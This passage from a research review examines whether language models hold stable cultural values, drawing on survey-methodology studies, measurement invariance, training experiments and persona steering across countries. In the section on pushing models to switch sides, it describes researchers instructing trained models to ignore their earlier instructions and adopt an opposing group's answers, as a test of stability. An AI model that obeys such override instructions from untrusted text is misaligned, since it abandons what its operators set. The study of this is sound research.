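A survey experiment about criminal courts gives some support to Zaller. Schuman and Scott report that adding an option for people without enough information raised "don't know" answers from 6.8% to 29.0% in 1974. If the extra 22% had been guessing on the standard form, about half of them would have called the courts too lenient. The difference between the two forms implies that roughly 80% did, close to the 85% among people who still gave an opinion. These people seem to have had a leaning, though not a firm one.

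*The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, divides answering into four stages: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgment and fitting it to the available answers. This is compatible with Zaller's account and helps explain why changes to a survey differ in their effects. Adding a middle option mainly affects the last stage. Asking about young drivers first probably affects how people understand the next question, because they may take "drivers in general" to mean everyone else.

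Models can produce similar shifts without going through these stages. A preference for the letter A, for example, has no obvious equivalent in a spoken interview.

### How closely people repeat their answers

The psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank 18 goals in life, such as freedom, and 18 ways of behaving, such as honesty. When they repeated the rankings more than a year later, a typical person's two rankings correlated at about 0.7 for goals and 0.6 for behaviour, as he reported in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973).

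The models that Kovač and colleagues tested without an assigned character had correlations both above and below these figures, including 0.84 for Mixtral and 0.47 for Llama-2-70B-chat. However, Rokeach's respondents had a year in which their values could change, while the models had only talked about a different topic. People who ranked their values twice in one week would probably give more similar rankings.

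Schwartz's questionnaire has a related weakness when it uses few questions per value. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* reports its internal consistency, an estimate of how closely scores from one set of questions would match scores from another, equally good set. Internal consistency ranged from 0.43 for tradition to 0.77 for stimulation on the 21-item version, and from 0.57 to 0.87 on a 57-item version. Two different pairs of questions about tradition could therefore rank the same people quite differently.

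Models can also answer the same question again immediately, with no memory of their previous answer. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models 53 questions from the European Social Survey 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 76.9% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15.1%. No comparable figure exists for people, because they remember their earlier answers.

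### Giving models the same tests

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja and colleagues rewrote Pew survey questions in ways known to shift people's answers. Separately, they added spelling errors that people should ignore. They asked each of nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families every question 50 times.

GPT-3.5 Turbo partly behaved like people. Leading phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree" raised its agreement by an average of 5.5 points. But three kinds of spelling error changed its answers to the same set of questions by 11.7 to 28.7 points. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern. According to the main text, spelling errors affected its answers to three of the five sets of questions, but the full results show a significant effect on only one.

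Another result may say more about answer labels than about wording. In a classic experiment that Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* describes, far more people opposed "allowing" speeches against democracy than supported "forbidding" them. Three untuned Llama 2 models showed the opposite pattern, by 42 to 60 points. Tjuatja and colleagues calculated this effect as

effect = share answering B ("no") to "allow" − share answering A ("yes") to "forbid"

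A model that always picks A scores −100 points on this measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that untuned models tend to choose A, which could explain the reversal.

The researchers in this study did not ask people the rewritten questions. They compared the direction of the models' shifts with that found in earlier human studies, but did not compare the size. The models are also now three years old.

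Newer studies also find that models depart from the human pattern. People tend to agree with statements, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that five models in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) leaned towards "no" in English. Its own tests found strong leanings towards "yes" in some models and "no" in others. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved average scores by about 0.20 on a 0–1 scale, although the underlying model had only 3.5 billion parameters.

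*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports human results for the same change. The experiment measured how much views on affordable housing depend on whether the housing is nearby, and randomised whether the "near" or "far" question came first. Question order changed the effect of distance by 0.036 for people, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.10 to 0.37 for four models. But the human estimate is imprecise, and the true change could be about 0.2, so only the two largest model changes clearly exceed it. The researchers did not directly test the difference between people and models.

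Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, provide a stronger comparison. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had already answered. It measures each trait with statements in both directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. As with Huang's two phrasings of each dilemma, this separates the trait from a general tendency to give high or low ratings:

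trait = midpoint + (average on forward items − average on reversed items) / 2

bias = (average on forward items + average on reversed items) / 2 − midpoint

On a five-point scale, a respondent who averages 4 on the statements about worrying and 2 on the statements about being calm has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A respondent who averages 4 on both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

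People who rated the forward items higher generally rated the reversed items lower, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across five traits. Models that rated the forward items higher generally rated the reversed items higher too, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.81. Bias explained 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people. It was weaker in the ten proprietary models, where it matched the human median on two of the five traits.

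The 81% to 90% is the share of the differences between models that is due to bias, not the share of any one model's answer. If training had made all models equally calm, even a small bias would explain most of the remaining differences. The models did cluster near the middle on the traits, which probably accounts for part of the contrast with people. The study tested personality and attitudes to risk, not cultural values.

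People also answer inconsistently, but this distorts comparisons less than inconsistency in models does. Human order effects follow a regular pattern. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) cites 72 datasets in which the share of people giving the same answer to two yes-or-no questions stayed nearly constant when the questions swapped places. Asking everyone a question in the same form works for comparing groups of people when the form shifts all their answers in a similar direction, but it works much less well when one model leans towards "yes" and another towards "no".

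### One model against a whole country

Comparing a model with a national average also makes the country look more consistent. If random inconsistency typically moves one person's answer by 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, it moves the average of 1,500 people by only 0.25 / √1,500, or about 0.006. A model is closer to a single respondent, so its random variation stays visible unless the researcher averages many runs. Averaging does not remove the effect of the form for either the country or the model, as the politics question shows.

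A model may instead resemble a mixture of many people, since it learned from many people's writing. Different answers across runs would then reflect disagreement within a population rather than inconsistency. This makes DeepSeek V4's varied answers look more reasonable. Claude Opus 4.6's uniform answers would be consistent for one person, but implausibly unanimous for a population.

Split-ballot experiments also can't provide a human flip rate, because nobody answers both forms. The politics experiment shows only that at least 13.9% of people would have answered differently on the other form. That is higher than the paraphrase flip rate of under 9% in Chandak and colleagues' test, but a paraphrase is a milder change than the one between the two forms.

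A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions in the same two forms. It would compare one model with one person, or an average over many models with an average over many people. Each person would answer both forms, far enough apart to forget the first answers. A control group would answer the same form twice, to measure how much people's answers vary when the form stays the same. People and models would have the same option to answer "don't know".

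### Measurement invariance

Even a perfectly stable score can be misleading if a questionnaire measures something different in models than in people. Psychologists call the requirement that it measure the same thing in both groups measurement invariance. They usually test it with a model of each answer:

answer = intercept + loading × value + noise

The value is the respondent's position on something like tradition, and the loading is how strongly the answer depends on that value. The intercept is the answer expected when the value is zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes three levels of invariance.

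| Level | What must match between groups | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The scores may not measure the same values |
| Metric | The loadings | Questions count for more in one group than in the other |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores are not directly comparable |

Suppose a model and a country have the same position on tradition, but the model's intercepts are 0.15 higher because it tends to agree with statements. The model will appear 0.15 more traditional than the country, a gap larger than the standard deviation between countries.

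Personality questionnaires have failed basic checks when given to language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a test of three models by Dorner and colleagues (2023), in which the models agreed with opposite statements and their answers did not group into the expected five traits. A standard reliability measure could still give a good score despite such problems. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), models' answers often group by whether agreeing with an item raises or lowers the trait score, instead of by trait, which is what a strong response bias would produce.

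Human surveys sometimes fail these tests too. Didenko and colleagues cite Sokolov's analysis, which found that only the pro-choice component of the emancipative values index, built from World Values Survey questions, was equivalent across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. Schwartz's questionnaire does better. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) found that a revised version reliably measured 15 of 19 values in the vast majority of groups.

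If Welzel is right, failing a strict test would not by itself invalidate a model's score. A questionnaire can measure tradition slightly differently in two countries and still mostly measure tradition in both. But if a model's score mostly reflects a tendency to agree, relaxing the requirement doesn't make the score a valid measure of tradition.

The usual test examines how answers vary together across respondents, so researchers also can't run it on a single model. They have to pool answers from many models, or from many characters played by one model, and the result may not apply to any particular model's default answers.

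Without invariance, a model's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map does not show that its values resemble those of the nearest country. Researchers can still compare answers to individual questions. For example, they can report that a model calls religion "not very important" while 42% of Americans call it very important, as long as they present this as a difference in answers, not as a measure of how religious the model is.

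## Whether a model has a cultural stance of its own

Measurement invariance does not establish whether a model has a position on tradition or family to measure. Researchers have defended or assumed four answers, and each predicts a different result when the form of a question changes.

### Four accounts

Studies that compare a model's values with a country's mostly assume that the model has one stable position on each value, and that every answer reflects that position with some error. If so, averaging answers over enough wordings and option orders should give a better estimate of that position, and the model should show the same position when it writes an essay or rates a job applicant.

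According to the role-play account, a model has no position of its own, only those of the characters it can play. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to someone who plays 20 questions without picking an object. Each answer rules out some objects, and at the end the player can name any object that fits the answers. They argue that a chatbot likewise keeps a set of possible characters open instead of committing to one. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) also warns against thinking that a chatbot settles on a single, well-defined character at the start of a conversation.

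*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač and colleagues, 2023) applies the role-play account to culture. It describes a model as a mixture of many perspectives. A prompt brings out one of them, sometimes unexpectedly. The paper compares four ways of inducing a chosen perspective across 16 models. If the role-play account is right, answers within one conversation should fit together as if one person had given them, but a new conversation may bring out a different perspective.

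A model could also have several firm stances, each tied to a type of task, just as someone can be a strict referee and a lenient uncle. Its position would then change with the task, but in the same way each time. Someone who had read 20 of its news articles could predict its position in the next one, though perhaps not in a video script.

Finally, a model may have no stance at all and answer each question without any lasting view, like the people in whom Converse found non-attitudes. In that case, option letters and other irrelevant details should affect its answers as much as the content does, and its answers in one format should do little to predict its answers in another.

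*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) comes close to this last view, since it denies that the cultural patterns in a model's output are internalised beliefs or stable mental schemas. But it accepts that the patterns are systematic and come from training and deployment. An auditor who wants to know what advice citizens will get can use a systematic pattern whether or not it counts as a belief.

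### How the accounts fit the evidence

On the dilemmas from Won and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was position-locked on every question, so its answers gave no evidence of a stance. GPT-5.5 was position-locked on none of them and took sides firmly, which is hard to explain if the question alone determined the answer.

Libovický found unusually strong correlations between Mistral's answers within one conversation, which gives the role-play account some support, although Mistral may simply have imitated its earlier answers. If a model can play a wide range of characters, its answers should also vary between separate runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 mostly gave identical answers when Wightman and colleagues tested it. Training may have left it with one dominant character. The role-play account would then predict nearly the same survey results as a stable disposition, and researchers could distinguish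 the two only by changing the context.

Context changes models' answers, sometimes in a consistent way. For example, all five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested leaned towards the Global South in vlogs. This pattern fits the idea that a model's stance depends on the task better than the idea that it has a single stance with random error.

Röttger and colleagues place the models they tested somewhere between having a single stable persona and being able to produce endless different characters. The models gave the same opinion on some propositions of the Political Compass Test however the researchers asked, but on others, prompting a model was more like drawing at random from a range of opinions. They point out that developers train chatbots towards certain default answers, which gives researchers a reason to look for defaults, and they suggest that more thorough training could make future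 models more consistent.

Whether a model appears to have a settled stance depends on what a researcher varies. Röttger and colleagues highlight one proposition that Mistral 7B always agreed with in the multiple-choice format and always disagreed with in its own writing. A researcher who varied only the wording would find a settled stance in either format, but the two stances would be opposite. Mistral may hold a different stance for each task. It may instead have a habit of agreeing with statements on a list and objecting to them in essays, in which case it has no stance on the proposition.

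No single account covers every model and question. Recent large models seem best described as having stances tied to particular tasks, on questions where their answers depend on what the options say. There is no reason to assume a stance when a model's answer depends on the letter labelling an option.

### "Do LLMs Have Values?"

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that models have a stable core. They observe that models "swing", answering the same subjective question differently on different occasions, but also show "rigidity", returning repeatedly to favoured answers and resisting correction. A hidden structure of preferences, which Zhang and colleagues call the model's values, would explain both, because answers would vary only within a limited range around a fixed centre.

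Their evidence for the two observations comes from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicting which emoji goes with a tweet, a task that has little to do with values. Each model answered each query five times at a low temperature, and its answers were inconsistent on more than half of the queries. To measure rigidity, the researchers subtracted accuracy from consistency, which gave 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. A positive gap means that a model repeats wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the model resists correction, because the measure involves no attempt to correct it.

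The main study, which is far larger, put 242 World Values Survey questions to 106 models in 625 contexts. The contexts combined four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. The researchers converted the answers from the models and from about 95,000 human respondents into scores on Schwartz's ten values, then measured how far each model was from the human average. The average distance was 0.98 for proprietary models and 0.75 for open models, against a human baseline of 0.53. In a smaller set of representative models, about half varied less than the population of any country. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization", meaning that the values cluster tightly at or beyond the edge of human diversity.

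The low variation is weak evidence of a core, because one person's answers would probably also vary less than those of their whole country. The distance from the human average is more interesting, but a tendency to pick high or low points on a scale could increase it for any value whose questions are mostly scored in the same direction.

Other results in the study are evidence against the models' values being rigid. Zhang and colleagues looked for the least intensive way to shift each of the ten values in two small models, starting with a prompt and moving on to reasoning, fine-tuning and full retraining. On a second dataset, 14 of their 20 recommendations were right. But a prompt alone was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always recommending a prompt would have been right more often than their method.

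A model that changes its answers when instructed to can still have a default stance, just as a lawyer can argue a case she does not believe in. The 17 cases contradict a different claim, that a model's core is largely immune to instructions.

The study's strongest results are those on context. Context and whether the model reasoned first together explained an average of 60% of the variation in value scores. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily under pressure, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Reasoning reduced the models' overall sensitivity to context by about 12%, but raised their sensitivity to risk by 13%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's values are "not a fixed personality", and the results do look more like stances tied to context than a fixed core with noise around it. Predicting scores in contexts left out of the analysis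 would be a stricter test.

### How training makes answers firm or loose

A model learns from text in which people disagree, and developers then train it further on chosen examples. If those examples all answer a question the same way, the model should learn a firm answer. If they conflict, it may have only a weak preference among answers, so small details of the prompt can change its answer.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has a cultural stance of its own. They took American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For half of the questions, they wrote 25 versions of each. They built 11 training sets for each pair of groups,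 varying the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

They trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters. Before training, these models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so they had no measurable opinions in this format. Liu and colleagues used three training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example answers.
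- Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has a model try several answers and rewards those that match a target.

Every model began with SFT. The five training paths were SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. To see which group a trained model resembled, the researchers calculated

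agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. Training amplifies an imbalance if the agreement score is further from 0.5 than the share of examples was:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

where p is group 1's share of the training examples. When 60% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Democrats 72% of the time after SFT. With 80% of examples from college graduates, it agreed with them 97% of the time.

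Part of this amplification comes from recording only the most likely answer. A model that had learned a 60% preference exactly would still give the majority answer every time. The amplification shrank but did not disappear when the researchers used the full probabilities. On questions with no training examples, the models moved in the same direction, but usually by less than expected from the mixture. Models that reasoned before answering followed the mixture fairly closely.

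A mixed training set doesn't always produce mixed opinions, and models with balanced scores can still be very different. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certain). With an evenly balanced training set, average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone but above 0.9 after SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO. The SFT models were close to undecided on many questions, while the models trained with all three methods firmly took one group's side on some questions and the other group's side on the rest.

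### Pushing models to switch sides

Liu and colleagues then told trained models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Their flip rate is the share of a model's answers for its preferred group that changed to the opposing group's answer. Unlike the flip rate used so far, it measures the effect of an explicit order rather than a harmless change in form. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on party questions after two stages of training.

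| Preference after stage one | Final preference | Trained versions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 3 | 0.58 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 20 | 0.14 |
| Republican | Republican | 23 | 0.02 |
| Democratic | Neutral | 4 | 0.05 |
| Republican | Neutral | 2 | 0.07 |

Models that stayed neutral throughout were by far the easiest to push. They flipped at an average rate of 0.58, although that average covers only three versions with very different rates (0.83, 0.65 and 0.26). Models that first learned one side's answers and later became neutral hardly flipped at all, so a neutral score alone does not make a model easy to push, and training history seems to matter more. The other two base models also flipped more often if they had started out neutral than if they had kept their first preference (0.37 against 0.17 for Qwen, and 0.38 against 0.06 for OLMo).

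If developers who want a balanced model train it on conflicting answers to the same question, its average answer may look fair while individual users get whichever answer their prompt favours. The balanced training sets in this experiment contained contradictory answers to rewordings of one question, whereas a company that trains a model to set out both sides, or to decline, gives it a consistent example to follow. Claude Opus 4.8, which refused to take a side on abortion every time Timoneda asked without revealing a view, may be very hard to sway. The experiment also used small models and American opinion groups, so it does not show how a large commercial model would handle disagreements between, say, Egyptians and Danes.

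A low flip rate can also reflect a preference for certain answer numbers rather than conviction. Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answers but kept the numbers running from 1 upwards. In most cases this reversed the effect of training, so models trained on more Democratic answers now gave fewer of them. The models had apparently learned to pick certain numbers as well as, or instead of, certain opinions. A model that firmly prefers "1" will resist an instruction to answer "4", regardless of which opinions those numbers represent.

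The researchers had the trained models answer maths problems, which contained no opinions or numbered options, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up a slight preference for the same group as their teachers, so training on labels can't explain everything. Averaged over this and two other kinds of task, the gap between smaller models whose teachers had opposed preferences was only one to six percentage points, compared with about 63 between the teachers on the questions they had trained on.

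### Consistency between writing and judging

In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model applies a value the same way when it writes and when it judges. They gave 24 models 158 principles on matters such as physical safety and national harmony. For each principle, a model wrote about 100 short exchanges, some meant to comply with it and some meant to violate it. They then cleared the conversation and asked the same model to label each exchange. Consistency is the share of exchanges whose label matched the original intention.

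With Chinese prompts, GPT-5.1 scored 99.8% and Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct scored 71.0%. The researchers audited 200 disagreements from across the test and traced 82% to the writing stage, where the model had not written the kind of exchange it was asked for. In only 15% had the judge reversed a correctly written example. If Qwen's disagreements followed that pattern, it reversed its judgment on about 4% of its exchanges, rather than the 29% its score might suggest.

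A high score can be just as misleading. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 90.2%, but fewer than 10% of its exchanges were meant as violations, so it could have scored 90.3% by labelling everything compliant. Wu and colleagues therefore also report a balanced score, which gives compliant and violating exchanges equal weight. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's balanced score was 50.9%, barely above the 50% it would have got by always giving the same label. Together, the two scores imply that it labelled only about 2% of its intended violations as violations, and that it was consistent mainly because it called almost every exchange compliant.

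The researchers also tried to remove the inconsistency through training. They added a penalty that grows with the distance between a model's internal activity when it processes its own exchange and when it processes a matching one from elsewhere. They tested this method on three small models and measured how well each recognised violations.

| Model | Gain over ordinary fine-tuning | Gain over fine-tuning that reweights the two labels |
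|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.1 points | 19.4 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.7 points | 3.4 points |

For Qwen3-1.7B, giving the labels different weights worked almost as well as the new method. Bringing the two kinds of internal activity closer together doesn't explain the gains either. In the same model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the distance between them by 33% and the new method reduced it by 37%, yet their results differed by 18 points.

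These gains are in accuracy at spotting violations, not in agreement between writing and judging. The prompt also included the principle in both roles, so VALCON tests whether a model can apply a rule it has been given. A model could do that perfectly without favouring the rule when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### A stance or a habit of answering

Training can make a model more consistent without giving it a stance. Liu and colleagues' one-sided training sets in effect trained for consistency, since all 25 versions of a question had the same answer. The resulting models resisted pressure but often followed the option number. Training on every option order could remove that flaw, and the model might then pass every test described so far that changes only the wording or the order, even if it had learned only how to fill in a questionnaire.

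One way to test whether a model has a cultural stance would be to train two copies on opposite answers to questions about how far grown children should defer to their parents, with the option order balanced. Both copies would then write free-text advice to the daughter who wants to move to another city, with no mention of a survey. Readers who did not know which copy wrote which text would record whether the advice was to go or stay. If the copies were 0.60 apart on the questionnaire but only 0.05 apart in their advice, the training would have changed little except their questionnaire answers. If the advice differed about as much as the answers, the copies would have a stance in the sense that matters to users.

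Tests should also vary the facts of the case. If the daughter's parents are violent, someone who values deference because families depend on mutual care has a reason to tell her to leave, but a model that recommends deference only out of habit would still tell her to stay. As a control, tests should change an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the city, which should not affect the advice. Passing both checks on topics outside its training would be much better evidence that a model has a stance than giving the same answer many times.

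## What alignment to a community's norms requires of a model

A language model may be able to serve a community well even if it has no cultural stance of its own, or has one the community would reject. Whether such a model counts as aligned depends on what alignment requires, and researchers often fail to distinguish three different requirements.

### Holding, matching and applying

The most demanding requirement is that the model holds the community's values as its own. A model that held typical Egyptian views on family duty would bring them to every task, including tasks that never mention Egypt. A weaker requirement is that the model's default stance matches the community's, whatever the reason. A third is that the model reliably applies a community's norms once told which community it serves.

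A model can meet one of these three requirements without meeting the others. Its default answers could match those of Danes, and it could still give Danish advice to a grown daughter in Cairo after learning where she lives. Another model's default answers could match no community's, yet it could advise women in Cairo and Copenhagen equally well. Khan and colleagues define alignment with a culture as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects that culture's common beliefs about what is desirable and proper. That definition could describe any of the three.

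If the right answer depends on whom the model serves, the model only needs to be able to apply a community's norms. A model used in both Egypt and Denmark can't hold both countries' values, or match both by default, where they conflict. The developer of a model for one country could try to make its default match that country's values, but could also name the country in hidden instructions at the start of every conversation. The default then matters mainly when those instructions are missing or don't settle the question.

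A model may not need to share a community's values to apply its norms. No list of norms covers every situation, so the model has to extend them to new cases, such as whether a son should track his elderly father's phone. Someone who shares the community's values can do this, but so can a good anthropologist who understands the community's reasons without sharing them. A model without convictions might abandon a norm as soon as a user objects, but a developer can test for that without first establishing what the model values.

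If a model's default answers change with the format or phrasing of a question, that is strong evidence that it doesn't hold a community's values, and any match with a community depends on the format. This instability doesn't show that the model will apply norms badly. It may even help the model apply them, since the small models that stayed neutral throughout the training experiment described earlier were the easiest to switch to another group's answers.

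An unstable default can still affect steered answers if steering moves the model only part of the way. As a rough model,

steered answer = k × community's position + (1 − k) × default answer

where k is 0 if naming the community has no effect and 1 if it replaces the default completely. If reversing the scale moves the default by 0.20 and k is 0.6, the steered answer moves by 0.08. If k is 0.9, it moves by only 0.02. A preference for certain option numbers is worse, because it can affect the steered answer directly. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), prompts shifted the three models that passed an attention check by large amounts, but could not move the models that failed it.

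### Steering models towards 15 countries

Khan and colleagues tested whether prompts could make their five models answer like people in 15 countries. One prompt told the model to imagine being a person from a named country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answer. The other came from software that searched for a better prompt, using half of the 180 questions and people's answers as training examples.

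They treated each set of answers as a list of scores from 0 to 1 and calculated

ratio = average distance between models and countries / average distance between countries

The ratio was 6.14 with the first prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries represent a population better than a model steered to do so.

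A model that gives single answers is at a disadvantage here, as in other comparisons with national averages. Figures given earlier show roughly how large the disadvantage is. National averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, so two countries are typically 0.16 apart on a question. Individual Americans' answers to the question about leisure time have a standard deviation of 0.22 around their average, and 0.30 would be plausible for a more divisive question.

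| Who answers | Typical distance from the country's average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always picks the option nearest the average | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Another country, on average | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| A random citizen of the country | 0.22 to 0.30 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Someone who picks options at random | 0.40 | 2.5 |

A real citizen would therefore also seem to represent the country less well than a foreign country does, and the models' ratio of 1.94 is only slightly higher than a citizen might get. This doesn't fully explain the models' high ratio, because the prompt asked for a typical person's answer, and a model that knew the country well could have scored below 1 by always picking the option nearest the average.

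Single answers can't explain the ratio of 6.14. Multiplying it by 0.16 gives a typical distance of almost 1, which would mean that on almost every question the model was at one end of the scale and a nearly unanimous population was at the other. Random answers would give a much smaller distance. Either the 0.114 and the distances come from different calculations, or something else went wrong with the first prompt, so the exact figure is hard to rely on. It is also unclear whether the numerator includes only matching pairs, such as the model steered towards Japan and Japan itself. If it includes every pair, even a perfect imitation of all 15 countries would have a ratio of about 0.93.

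A fairer test compares the distribution of answers a model predicts with the distribution people actually give. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models what percentage of people would choose each answer, then compared these percentages with the World Values Survey. The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical, and it falls as more answers would have to move, or move farther along the scale, to make them match. For China, GPT-5 scored 0.835 without steering, 0.895 when told to answer as a member of the country, and 0.904 when it was also given five examples of real answers and prompted in Chinese. The remaining distance of about 0.10 is somewhat smaller than the typical gap between two countries in Khan and colleagues' data, although the questions differ. These scores show that GPT-5 can predict a population's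 answers fairly well, which is different from giving its members good advice.

The effect of prompting also varies by model. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a detailed prompt reduced a Gemma model's cultural distance from Denmark from 2.14 to 1.19, but a Llama model's only from 1.71 to 1.68. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) had recommended naming the culture in the prompt because the method is flexible and works in any language, but cautioned that it depends on how accurately the model can represent people from other cultures.

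### Right direction and right size

*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that steering can still work when the format changes. Asseri and Asseri tested JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They gave it Hofstede's 24 questions in English and Arabic, with one of 12 Saudi personas, one of 12 matching American personas, or no persona. Each of the resulting 1,200 prompts ran 30 times in each of eight formulations, for 288,000 answers. The formulations included a reversed scale, a third-person description of the respondent, and all 24 questions in one request.

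They subtracted the American personas' scores on the six dimensions from the Saudi personas' scores, and compared the result, d, with the same difference in Hofstede's published scores, h:

direction = (d · h) / (|d| × |h|)

share covered = (d · h) / |h|²

discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

d · h is the product of the two differences on each dimension, summed over all dimensions, and |h| is the overall size of the published difference. Direction is 1 if the two patterns are identical apart from size, and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that ignored nationality would have a discrepancy of 100%.

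In English, direction stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 in all eight formulations. The Arabic figures imply a range of about 0.71 to 0.80. The share covered was 87% to 107% in English but 42% to 72% in Arabic, and the discrepancy was between 58% and 74% in both languages. JEV's answers therefore consistently shifted in the right direction, but the differences between its Saudi and American answers were far from the published ones.

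The table gives the Saudi score minus the American score on each dimension, for JEV in English under the main formulation and for two published Saudi profiles.

| Dimension | JEV | Hofstede | Almutairi and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +36.8 | +55 | +32 |
| Individualism | −73.6 | −66 | −43 |
| Masculinity | +9.6 | −2 | −19 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +15.5 | +34 | +18 |
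| Long-term orientation | −33.0 | +10 | +1 |
| Indulgence | −43.2 | −16 | −54 |

Individualism and power distance account for most of the difference Hofstede found between Saudi Arabia and the United States. A model that reproduced only those two gaps, and treated Saudis and Americans as identical in everything else, would score 0.91 for direction with a discrepancy of 41%. JEV does worse on both measures, so a model needs little more than a well-known contrast to show a stable direction here.

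The right size for the gaps between Saudis and Americans is also uncertain. JEV's gap on indulgence is nearly three times Hofstede's but smaller than the one from Almutairi and colleagues. Its gap on long-term orientation had the wrong sign in every formulation and both languages, and that dimension accounts for just over half of the squared discrepancy in the table. The published gap on that dimension is small, so the large size of JEV's gap is a bigger problem than its sign. Asseri and Asseri treat Hofstede's scores as a benchmark, not as the truth about Saudis and Americans today, because the two samples were not matched.

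These results contradict Khan and colleagues less than they seem to. Khan and colleagues measured how far a model's answers are from a country's, while Asseri and Asseri measured the difference between two sets of answers from the same model, which cancels out any constant bias. If Saudis average 0.70 on a question about deference and Americans 0.40, a model that answers 0.90 as a Saudi and 0.60 as an American gets the 0.30 difference right, but its American answer is closer to the Saudi average than to the American one. A correct difference is not enough, because a user gets only one of those answers.

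JEV's answers without a persona were also fairly steady. On a scale with its American personas at 0 and its Saudi personas at 1, they fell between −0.26 and 0.13 in 15 of the 16 combinations of formulation and language. The exception was the third-person description in Arabic, at 0.53. Asking in Arabic without naming a country did not reproduce the published order of the two countries, so a developer can't rely on the user's language to steer the model.

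When Asseri and Asseri wrote the persona description in one language and the questions in the other, they found that the smaller difference in Arabic came mostly from the language of the questions, which lowered the share by 29.5 points, compared with 3.9 for the language of the description. On whether employees should ever break an organisation's rules, Saudi and American personas differed in English but hardly at all in Arabic. The study used only one Arabic translation, so its wording may be responsible. Adding an age and gender to the persona also weakened the national difference, from 96% to 85% in English and from 81% to 57% in Arabic. That might be accurate if young Saudis and young Americans are more alike than Saudis and Americans in general, but the study had no answers from matched groups of people to check it against.

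Models that write text show a similar pattern. In *Jury Duty* (2026), six models rated images, and giving the models a Chinese or American persona never moved their ratings in the wrong direction. The average error was 0.81 rating points when the persona matched the culture of the image and 1.09 when it didn't. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports small but consistent gains from matching the persona or the prompt language to the participants' nationality.

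### From a few dimensions to the rest

A developer who shows that a model matches a country on individualism may want to claim that it matches on everything else. Khan and colleagues tested this kind of inference by having their models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

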